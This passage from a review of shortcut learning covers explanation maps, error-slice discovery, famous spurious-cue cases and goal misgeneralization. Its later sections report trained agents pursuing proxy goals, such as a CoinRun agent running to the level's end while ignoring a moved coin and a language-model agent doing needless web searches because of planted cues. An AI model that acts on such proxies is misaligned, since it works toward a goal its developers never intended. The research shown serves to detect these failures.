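They also studied a simple program that detects manufacturing defects by comparing a product's picture with pictures of flawless ones. Its explanation maps mostly highlighted the defects but also included some of the background. An ordinary map would have shown that the background mattered, but not why. The researchers broke the maps down into coarse and fine detail and found that the background scores came from very fine detail. When they replaced the software that shrinks the pictures with a better version that smooths out such detail, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. An earlier study, *The Clever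 Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), found that every detector it examined relied on the wrong features in at least some cases.

### Testing explanations on planted cues

These successes don't show how often maps miss a shortcut, because nobody knows how many the researchers overlooked. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore planted the cues themselves. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

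The researchers used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a cue to all the training pictures in one class, such as the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The cue was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

They confirmed reliance on the cue with a targeted ablation that adds the cue instead of removing it. They took pictures without the cue that the model had not placed in the marked class, added the cue, and counted how many changed to that class. This share is the spurious score:

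$$\Pr\big(\text{answer with the cue is the marked class} \mid \text{answer without it is another class}\big).$$

A model counted as faulty if it had a score above 0.85, and as sound if its scores were below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. The study therefore covers very strong shortcuts, which should be easier to detect than weak ones.

Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation:

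- **Explanation maps.** They used plain gradient maps, SmoothGrad and two other variants, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop.
- **Concept-based explanations.** With a method called TCAV, the user collects pictures that show a concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag. TCAV finds the direction in the model's internal features that distinguishes these pictures from others, then measures how strongly a class score responds to movement in that direction.
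- **Rankings of training cases.** These estimate which training pictures had the most influence on the model's error for a given test picture.

For the maps, the researchers used a measure of visual similarity. By their own scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. Unrelated natural images score below 0.005. The ideal map below highlights only the cue, and the ranges cover all three tasks:

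| Maps compared | Tag, three methods | Tag, Guided Backprop | Blur, three methods | Blur, Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map and the ideal map, cue present | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps, cue absent | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Faulty and sound models' maps, cue present | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |

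In the first row, maps usually highlighted the tag when the faulty model relied on it but did not single out the blur. Even someone who suspected the blur could have wrongly ruled it out after looking at these maps.

Maps also highlighted tags that a model didn't use. For dog breeds, gradient maps from the sound model, which didn't use the tag, were more similar to the ideal map for the tag (similarity 0.76) than the faulty model's maps were (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to run an ablation but doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut.

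The second row represents an engineer who doesn't know the cue and sees only pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues argue that high similarity in this row would mean the maps are unlikely to alert the engineer, and they conclude that the maps don't reliably reveal unknown cues. But three of the four methods scored between 0.22 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. Only the Guided Backprop maps were moderately or highly similar.

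Low scores don't show that the engineer would notice a problem either. The engineer has only one model, with no sound version to compare it with. Two sound models trained from different random starting points might also produce rather different maps, and the study doesn't measure that difference. The second row is therefore little evidence either way. It also doesn't cover an engineer who looks at pictures containing an unsuspected cue, which is how Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag.

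The results for the other two kinds of explanation depend more on how the methods work. TCAV tests only the concepts a user supplies. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but not reliance on the blur. When they supplied only medically relevant parts of the hand, a statistical test found no difference between the faulty and sound models, though that doesn't prove there is none. Ranking the training pictures by influence can reveal a tag if the test picture has one, because the top-ranked pictures then tend to have it too. But the user must choose such a test picture and notice what the top-ranked pictures have in common.

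The researchers also tried to find concepts automatically by dividing pictures into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of cases and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### The study with 200 people

To test whether explanations help people, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to assess classifiers of dog breeds. They told one group about possible irrelevant cues and gave the other no hint. Participants saw the model's predictions with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a ranking of training cases or no explanation. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings, with asterisks for the results that the researchers marked as statistically significant:

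| Explanation | Sound model, no hint | Sound model, hint | Faulty model, no hint | Faulty model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Ranking of training cases | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only TCAV led participants to reject the faulty model, and only when they had the hint, with a median rating of 2. Among people who saw maps, the hint did not change the faulty model's median rating.

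The explanations did have some effect. Without a hint, people who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores gave the sound model a 4 and the faulty one a 3, while those who saw no explanation gave both a 4. The maps may have raised doubts, though not enough for people to reject the model. Rankings lowered the sound model's rating as well, so they seem to have made people more sceptical in general.

Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse. Participants who received the hint but no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the sound one, which suggests that a one-point difference can arise by chance.

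Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the field. The study therefore doesn't show that specialists would miss the same cues, especially if they could inspect hundreds of maps or group them with SpRAy.

The claim that explanation maps fail people who don't know the cue is based mostly on this user study, because the similarity scores there are inconclusive. The evidence that maps miss a blurred background and highlight unused tags is stronger, because the researchers had measured the models' reliance on these cues. Maps can still suggest cues that nobody had suspected, but maps that show nothing unusual are only weak evidence that a model has no shortcut.

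### Grouping a model's errors

Slice discovery looks for unknown failures in a model's mistakes instead of in its explanations. It tries to find groups of cases, called slices, that share some characteristic and on which the model does unusually badly. For example, a model that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs would do badly on collapsed lungs without drains. But hospital records may not state which X-rays show a drain, so researchers can't just look up the model's accuracy on that slice.

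Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe an algorithm with three steps:

1. **Embed.** A model such as CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar lists, and so does text that describes them.
2. **Slice.** A statistical model divides the cases into groups that look alike and have the same kind of error.
3. **Describe.** The algorithm averages the numbers for each group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. From a large collection of phrases, it then picks the one that best matches the difference.

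In the second step, let $z_i$ be the numbers for image $i$, $y_i$ its correct label, $\hat y_i$ the model's answer and $S$ the group. The algorithm chooses the groups that maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S=j)\,P(z_i \mid S=j)\,P(y_i \mid S=j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i \mid S=j)^{\gamma}.$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes the algorithm group images more by their label and the model's answer, and less by how alike they look. Without the terms for $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$, the algorithm would group similar images whether or not the model got them right.

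Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The slices were rare kinds of case, cases with many wrong labels, or cases that broke a correlation between the label and another feature. Some of the models were real and others were simulated. Domino found only 36% of the slices, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods found.

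A much simpler method did better than Domino's second step on the slices that break a correlation, which matter most for shortcuts. It sorts cases only by their correct label and the model's answer, so all the collapsed lungs the model called healthy form one group. This result is plausible because if a model relies heavily on chest drains, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will have no drain. Domino's descriptions were correct about as often as its groups. In the photographs, its first choice of phrase named the right feature for 41.0% of the correlation slices, and one of its top ten did for 55.4%.

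Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security, because a model may fail on slices the tools don't find.

### Whether the groups help people

A group of errors is useful only if someone describes it correctly. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that recognises objects in everyday photographs. Without planting any errors, the researchers used Domino and another algorithm, PlaneSpot, to group pictures in which the model often missed an object such as a train, a giraffe or broccoli. For comparison, they made groups of randomly chosen errors.

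Each student saw 20 pictures from each of 12 groups and described the kind of picture on which they thought the model did badly. The researchers then looked for other pictures that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the model's usual accuracy for that object. They found enough matching pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

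| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. More than a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were still wrong, although the students could describe the pictures.

Descriptions were no more reliable when a group seemed to have a clear theme. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two algorithms' groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms select errors. If a model recognises most trains in snow but misses a few, an algorithm may group the few it missed, and anyone who sees that group will wrongly conclude that snow is the problem.

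People also interpreted the same pictures differently. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the two algorithms' groups and all different for 30%. For one group, all three agreed that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. Even a correct description like this identifies a weakness but not necessarily a shortcut, since the broccoli may just be small or partly hidden.

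### When the shortcut hardly ever fails

Slice discovery needs labelled cases on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If every collapsed lung in the data has a drain and no healthy lung does, relying on the drain causes no errors for an algorithm to group. A few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose a test set has 10,000 X-rays, the cue suggests the wrong answer in 10 of them, and the model makes 500 other errors. Even if the model gets all 10 wrong, they are only 2% of its errors. *FailureAtlas* (2025) notes that existing methods can't find failures outside the data they are given. It studies programs that generate images from text, for which researchers can create as many new test cases as they like by writing new prompts.

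*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches a model's internal features for patterns that lead it to give the same answer to cases from different classes. Nobody has to name or label the cues, but the method still requires labelled cases that the model gets wrong.

Other recent methods use language models to suggest what might be going wrong. *GH-ESD* (2025) generates hypotheses about errors in locating objects and tests them statistically. *SpurLens* (2025) looks for cues that models use when answering questions about images. It compares accuracy on pictures with and without each candidate cue. This has the same weakness as comparing patients with and without a pacemaker, because the two sets of pictures may differ in other ways.

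*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) addresses this problem for text by adding automatic ablations. A language model reads examples without their labels and writes small programs that check for possible cues, such as a negation. UNMASK keeps only the cues that predict a label in both of two separate parts of the data. It then takes examples where a cue predicts the wrong label and checks whether the classifier gives that label unusually often. For cues that pass this test, a language model rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing their meaning, a second model checks the edits, and UNMASK measures the change in the classifier's output.

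On MultiNLI, UNMASK found cues that researchers already knew about, including negation and words shared by both sentences. Ablations confirmed that BERT relied on 9 of 10 candidate cues and RoBERTa on 6, even though both were trained on the same data. On film reviews and similar texts, the ablations confirmed none.

Automating the list could greatly increase the chance that it includes the right cue. The results on MultiNLI don't show by how much, since researchers had published these cues years earlier and the language model's training data may have included them. A stricter test would use a new cue and not tell the investigator what it is, as blind audits of language models do. UNMASK also can't confirm a cue that never fails in the data, because it checks for cases where the cue points to the wrong label.

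Explanations don't have this restriction, because they can expose a cue in cases the model gets right. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, combine explanations with automatic descriptions. They explain a classifier's answer for a recording by silencing different combinations of tenth-of-a-second segments and estimating how much each segment matters. They keep the most important 10% of the recording, and six audio models describe it. A language model then summarises the descriptions of 30 recordings per class as a few recurring sounds and keeps those that at least three of the six models reported.

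The researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always occurred together with another sound. They judged that a classifier had learned the shortcut if it did significantly worse on recordings without the second sound. The score below averages accuracy on the target class and on all other classes, so a classifier that never recognised the target would get at most 0.5:

| Target and accompanying sound | Score with the accompanying sound | Score without it | Relevant sound reported |
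|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The method clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts and described the fourth vaguely. It also reported nothing about clocks for the classifier that had not learned to use them. The method did not need recordings on which the shortcut failed, and the researchers used such recordings only to check the results.

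The test was fairly easy, however, because the accompanying sound was present in every training example of the target class. The audio models also got some descriptions wrong, mistaking applause for an explosion and a small dog's cry for sneezing. Even when a description is correct, a person still has to decide whether it names a shortcut. The method reported "crowd noise" for a classifier trained on applause without laughter, and that noise could be part of applause or a shortcut for recognising it.

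## How the best-known shortcuts were found

In many stories about shortcuts, a system does well in testing, people start to use it, and someone discovers by accident that it relies on the wrong thing. The table below compares this pattern with twelve often-cited cases, leaving out cues that researchers planted. "Suspicion tested" means that researchers named the cue before they looked for it, and a "general check" is one that needed no named cue. The cases about insects, fish, chorales and rulers come from *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay that lists real examples alongside a famous doubtful one.

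| Task | Cue | Stage | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentence pairs (SNLI) | Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" | Public dataset | General check: hiding one sentence |
| Recognising horses | Source tag in the corner | Public dataset | General check: explanation maps |
| Detecting pneumonia | Signs of the hospital, such as a metal token | Research model | General check: testing at other hospitals |
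| Detecting COVID-19 | Side markers, image borders, patients' position | Research model | General check: testing on other data, then explanation maps |
| Predicting death from pneumonia | History of asthma | Research model | General check: reading a model's rules |
| Identifying insects | Bubbles around the specimens | Research model | General check: an explanation map |
| Identifying fish | The boat in the photograph | Competition dataset | General check: a separate test set |
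| Detecting hip fractures | Patient and hospital variables, such as the scanner | Research model | Suspicion tested |
| Detecting melanoma | Ink marks on the skin | Product on the market | Suspicion tested |
| Telling Bach's chorales from students' | Notes in a bottom corner of the page | Research model | Chance: a visitor looked through the scores |
| Recognising cartons | Chinese watermark | Public dataset | Unclear |
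| Detecting skin cancer | Ruler beside the lesion | Research model | Unclear |

Researchers found seven of the shortcuts through general checks, two by testing a suspicion and one by chance. How the other two were found is unclear. None is known to have been found by accident after deployment. Only one case involved a product on the market, and the researchers in that case were looking for the cue.

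Some of these classifications are debatable. Researchers found the asthma rule while comparing the accuracy of several methods, so luck played a part. The chorales example comes from a story that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told in 2011 about looking through a friend's data. But even if the asthma rule and both unclear cases counted as chance, general checks would still be the most common route, with six cases against four for chance.

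The cues came as a surprise, as popular accounts say. Researchers are known to have named the cue before testing for it in only two cases, so targeted ablations alone would probably have missed most of the shortcuts on the list. In several other cases, such as the horse tag and the COVID-19 markers, another method found the cue and ablations later confirmed it.

The fish classifier failed on the competition's validation set, but someone still had to work out that the boat indicated the species. In *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech describes using explanation maps to look for the cues a network used in chest X-rays. One patient had signs of pneumonia in the right lung, and the network estimated a 5% chance of pneumonia, higher than its estimate for about 97.5% of the collection. In the map, however, parts of that lung counted against pneumonia, and the strongest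 evidence for it came from the bottom edges of the image. Other maps highlighted the word "PORTABLE", which marks X-rays taken at the bedside.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich hired students to photograph insects from 54 classes, stored in alcohol in boxes sorted by class. The students worked through one box at a time, and different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days, so the bubbles differed between classes. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the image regions it used showed that it was relying on the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Few people would have thought to ablate the bubbles. Dietterich advised randomising "even if you don't know what you are controlling for".

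### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a project at several institutions compared ways to predict whether a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. Another method produced readable rules, and according to one of them, a history of asthma lowered the risk of death.

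Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their risk of dying to below average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have denied patients with asthma the care that lowered their risk.

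This shortcut is unusual because asthma is medically relevant. The rule worked only as long as asthma patients kept getting extra care, so tests at hospitals that provided that care would not have exposed the problem.

The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to remove it, such as deleting the asthma entry from the data, but rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. In terms of the earlier formula, the researchers feared that $c$, the chance that their list included the harmful cue, was low. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

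Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which has 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a type of model that people can read one term at a time:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, and $g$ converts the probability of death into log odds. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ is the joint effect of two features. The model had 56 terms, and a doctor can view each as a graph and redraw or delete it. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so making it readable did not reduce accuracy here.

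The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not recognised as a problem. Caruana and colleagues suspect these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but did not confirm it.

With only 46 features, someone could easily have listed every possible cue and ablated each in turn. It was harder to recognise which effects made no medical sense. Reading every term also becomes impractical in larger models. Caruana and colleagues built another model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They looked at its predictions for three patients instead of examining every term. In slides from a later talk, *Transparent ML* (2017), Caruana was still asking what other bad patterns the rule-based method had missed.

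### Ink on the skin

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested whether the ink affected a melanoma detector approved as a medical device for the European market. The detector's developers had trained it on more than 120,000 images.

The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it. They also cropped the pictures to cut the ink out. The counts below follow from the percentages they report:

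| Pictures | Melanomas detected | Benign moles wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The pictures with and without ink are counterfactual pairs made with a real pen instead of an image editor. Ink more than tripled the false alarms, but the AUC fell much less, presumably because ink raised the scores of melanomas as well as moles and left their ranking mostly unchanged. A researcher who looked only at the AUC could have underestimated the problem.

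The network raised fewer false alarms on the cropped pictures than on pictures that had never had ink, so cropping did more than remove the ink. Something else around the lesion, or the lesion's size in the frame, probably affected the network's answers too.

The experiment shows that the network responded to the ink, but not how much harm this does in practice. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common on melanomas in the training pictures. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* objects that the network may be using ink as a sign of a doctor's concern, which could make it more accurate on real patients. On this view, only a field trial could settle the matter. This is a fair point about average accuracy, but a doctor who marks a mole and then consults the program presumably wants an independent opinion, and the ink pushes the program towards agreeing with the doctor.

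### The tank detector

The most famous shortcut may never have existed. In the usual version of the story, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks among trees. The network did perfectly on held-back photographs but failed on new ones, because the photographers had taken all the original pictures with tanks on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, uses the story as its classic example of a spurious correlation, though it introduces it with "Legend has it".

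*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, which differ on almost every detail. Depending on the version, the events take place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War, and the cue is clouds, shadows, the time of day or the way someone developed the film. The researchers discover the mistake within hours, after the Pentagon runs its own tests, or after a failed demonstration to the military. None leads back to a first-hand report. *Detecting Tanks*, a separate attempt to trace the story, notes that an early printed version, a 1992 article by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, calls it a "legend" and gives no source. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story almost word for word in a book the same year but left out "legend".

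In 1962 and 1963, a real tank project took place at Philco-Ford, where Laveen Kanal and colleagues built a network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. An early report from the project describes a processing step that removed differences in absolute brightness, so the network probably did not simply learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

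The story most likely began with a remark from an audience member. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in a 2013 email that he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier on a network that detected tanks. He stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, so the network might have learned only to tell bright from dim. The essay suggests that as people repeated this remark, they came to describe the possible flaw as an actual one, and that the Army's secrecy kept Kanal's team from correcting the story. This is plausible but unproven, and it isn't certain that Fredkin heard a talk about Kanal's project. If the account is right, the story began with a suspicion that, as far as anyone knows, nobody tested, and later retellings added the claim that the flaw was discovered after delivery.

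The AI Incident Database even lists the story as an incident, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", and *Report 422* under that entry is a copy of the essay.

### How retelling changes the true cases

True stories also get simpler and more dramatic as they are retold. The press report quoted in the essay said that a ruler in the picture made a skin cancer classifier more likely to call a tumour malignant, but Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* says the network was "actually" looking for the ruler. Geirhos and colleagues write that the pneumonia model made reasonably good predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all", but Zech himself says such models also learned features that worked at other hospitals.

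Delzer and Bender list a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them as a popular example, alongside the horse tag. Its creators trained it badly on purpose, to see whether explanations would help people notice the flaw, so it is not included in the table.

Cues also look more obvious once someone has found them. Mahmood and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations in Radiology*, call the hospitals' metal tokens obvious "in hindsight". Yet covering the tokens would not have removed the shortcut, because other parts of the X-rays also revealed which hospital they came from.

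### Shortcuts that nobody found

The table includes only shortcuts that someone found and described, which could badly distort its counts. Shortcuts in products may be less likely to become public, because few outsiders can test products and companies have little reason to publish their own failures. If research models and products each had 50 shortcuts, but 10 became public from research models and only one from products, then 10 of the 11 known shortcuts would be in research models. Only one of the table's twelve cases involves a product, but products could still have many undiscovered shortcuts.

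*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* takes the scarcity of real examples as evidence that biased datasets seldom make deployed systems useless. If they often did, the essay argues, people would not need a fifty-year-old fiction to illustrate the problem. It also cites a 2011 study in which a classifier trained on ImageNet's cars scored 57% there and 36% on cars from PASCAL VOC, a clear loss but far from total failure. This is reasonable evidence that image classifiers seldom fail completely, but weaker evidence about partial failures, which are harder to notice. For example, the melanoma detector was already on the market when Winkler and colleagues tested it with ink markings.

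Some failures surface in use, but without an explanation. In 2015, Google Photos labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, which caused a public outcry. Google didn't explain the error, so nobody outside the company can say whether a shortcut was responsible. The Soviet army's anti-tank dogs in the Second World War are the clearest match for the popular plot on the essay's list. The army trained them on its own tanks, and in battle they sought out Soviet tanks instead of German ones, apparently because they recognised the fuel.

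The table can't be used to rank the methods either. Seven of the discoveries came from general checks, which shows that such checks can work. But nobody has counted the checks that missed a shortcut, so we don't know how often they fail. Sound models rarely become famous, and people are much less likely to mention the hip fracture model from Adelaide, which did equally well on balanced patients, than the one that failed.

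Dates suggest roughly how long a cue can go unnoticed. SNLI appeared in 2015, and the studies of its giveaway words in 2018. The horse pictures date from 2007, and Lapuschkin and colleagues described the source tag on them in 2019, although *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also credits another paper with the discovery. Researchers had used the 1,000-class version of ImageNet for over a decade before Li and colleagues published their study of the carton watermark in 2023. In the pneumonia data, which far fewer people used, the patterns for chest pain and lung disease went unrecognised for about twenty years. These figures are upper limits, since someone may have noticed a cue earlier without publishing it.

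Heavy use did little to expose these shortcuts. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports that the winning method in the PASCAL VOC competition often relied on context or other correlations instead of detecting the object.

More cues probably remain undiscovered. According to Dartmouth Health, Schilling and colleagues studied models that seemed to tell from knee X-rays whether a person drinks beer. Such models can use differences in equipment or markers from the clinic. The researchers had little success removing these cues because the models learned other hidden patterns instead. The models could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

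## Changing cues and interfaces for trained agents

Researchers looked for shortcuts in agents that play video games before they looked for them in language-model agents. These game-playing agents are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and they contain no language model. Games suit targeted ablation because a researcher can move one object, leave everything else unchanged and let the agent play again.

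### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Running right therefore earns the same reward as going to the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

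The success rate alone can hide an agent's reliance on a shortcut, because the agent can pick up the coin by accident on its way to the end of the level. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, close to the 55.5% for a baseline agent. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidental pickups by working out how often an agent would touch the coin if it couldn't see it.

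Moving the coin showed that the agent was not following it, but left at least two explanations: the agent might have been running right or heading for the end wall. To find out which, the researchers made the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward each situation will bring. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so the two networks had learned different cues even though they trained together on the same levels.

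Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level taught the agent to find them anywhere. But someone has to know to vary the coin's position. The training levels already had many different layouts, and the agent still learned the shortcut. Langosco and colleagues knew to vary the coin's position because they set out to demonstrate this kind of failure.

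### Pong and other edited games

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found an unexpected shortcut in the Atari game Pong. They built agents whose decisions people can read as a tree of simple rules. The rules for Pong compared the vertical positions of the agent's and the opponent's paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, so the correlation between the vertical positions of its paddle and the ball is above 99%.

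The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible but let it keep playing. Scores fell to the level of random play for both the readable agents and ordinary neural networks. Explanation maps for the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so their play had looked sensible. A readable agent trained without information about the opponent learned to play well whether or not the opponent was visible.

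*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) makes such edits to many Atari games by changing values in the game's memory. Most of the edits make the game easier, such as stopping all the cars in a road-crossing game. About 130 people tried 15 edited games, and their scores clearly rose on 13 of them. Agents trained with the most robust standard method lost more than half their score on 10 of the 15, and agents trained with the other methods lost more.

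However, the researchers chose edits that most agents handled badly, so these figures don't show how common shortcuts are. A drop shows only that the agent depended on something the edit changed, which might be a particular cue or the familiar look of the game. In Pong, the alteration confirmed a shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues had already found by reading the rules, although Blüml and colleagues argue that altering a game is the only way to expose shortcuts explicitly.

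### Testing stories about explanation maps

Editing a game can also test claims based on explanation maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 such claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers. Only three had any further experimental support. Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own choosing on two games.

The best-known example concerns Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel, so people concluded that the agents had learned to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole wall of bricks sideways, tunnel included. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the map should have highlighted the tunnel about as strongly in its new place. Instead, the highlighting depended on where the tunnel was, even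 when the researchers moved the ball and paddle too. This removes the evidence that the agents had learned to aim at tunnels but doesn't prove that they hadn't, because the researchers measured the maps and not where the agent aimed.

In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the score displayed on the screen. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These edits changed how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died earlier, and it did worst with the random numbers. But the maps looked much the same under every edit, so they could not have shown which edits would reduce the reward.

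The third hypothesis was that the Amidar agent attends more to nearby enemies. This seemed obvious from the maps, but an enemy's distance had no substantial link to its highlighting across 1,000 measured frames. Moving the enemies made no clear difference either.

### A planted cue for web search

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, applied this kind of test to language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their agent could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, where search helps, and 500 mathematics questions, where code helps. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whichever tools the agent used.

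In each training run, the researchers attached one cue to every question of one type and none of the other. Three cues had something to do with searching:

- a label that looks like a web index number
- a "[REFERENCE]" tag
- an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that look up documents

Three other cues, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, suggested code. None of the cues contained information about whether a question needed a tool.

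After training, the researchers gave the agent mathematics questions with and without the cue and compared how often it searched the web. This comparison gives the paired difference from the earlier formula, where the behaviour measured is a needless search. DeepMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems, and GSM8K contains school word problems that the agent had not trained on.

| Cue attached to factual questions in training | DeepMath: searches without cue | With cue | GSM8K: searches without cue | With cue |
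|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Answer tags | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| "[REFERENCE]" | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |

The cues raised the agent's search rate by up to 39.2 percentage points. The same cues changed the search rate by less than 2 points in an agent trained without them, so the first agent must have learned to link the cues with searching during training.

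A test that checked only final answers could easily have missed this, so the choice of what to measure matters here, as it did with the melanoma detector. With the web index label, accuracy fell only from 54.0% to 53.4% on DeepMath and from 84.4% to 83.0% on GSM8K, because the agent often searched and still solved the problem.

### Why code cues had no effect

The code-related cues had almost no effect. The researchers attached them to the mathematics questions in training and then counted needless Python calls on factual questions. The largest rise was 5.2 points, but calls also rose by 4.1 points in an agent that had never trained with that cue. Some cues evidently make a model slightly more likely to run code even when it has learned no shortcut, so the comparison with an agent trained without the cue is essential.

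Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the agent learned. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. In their view, a cue can become linked only to a tool that the agent has learned to use reliably.

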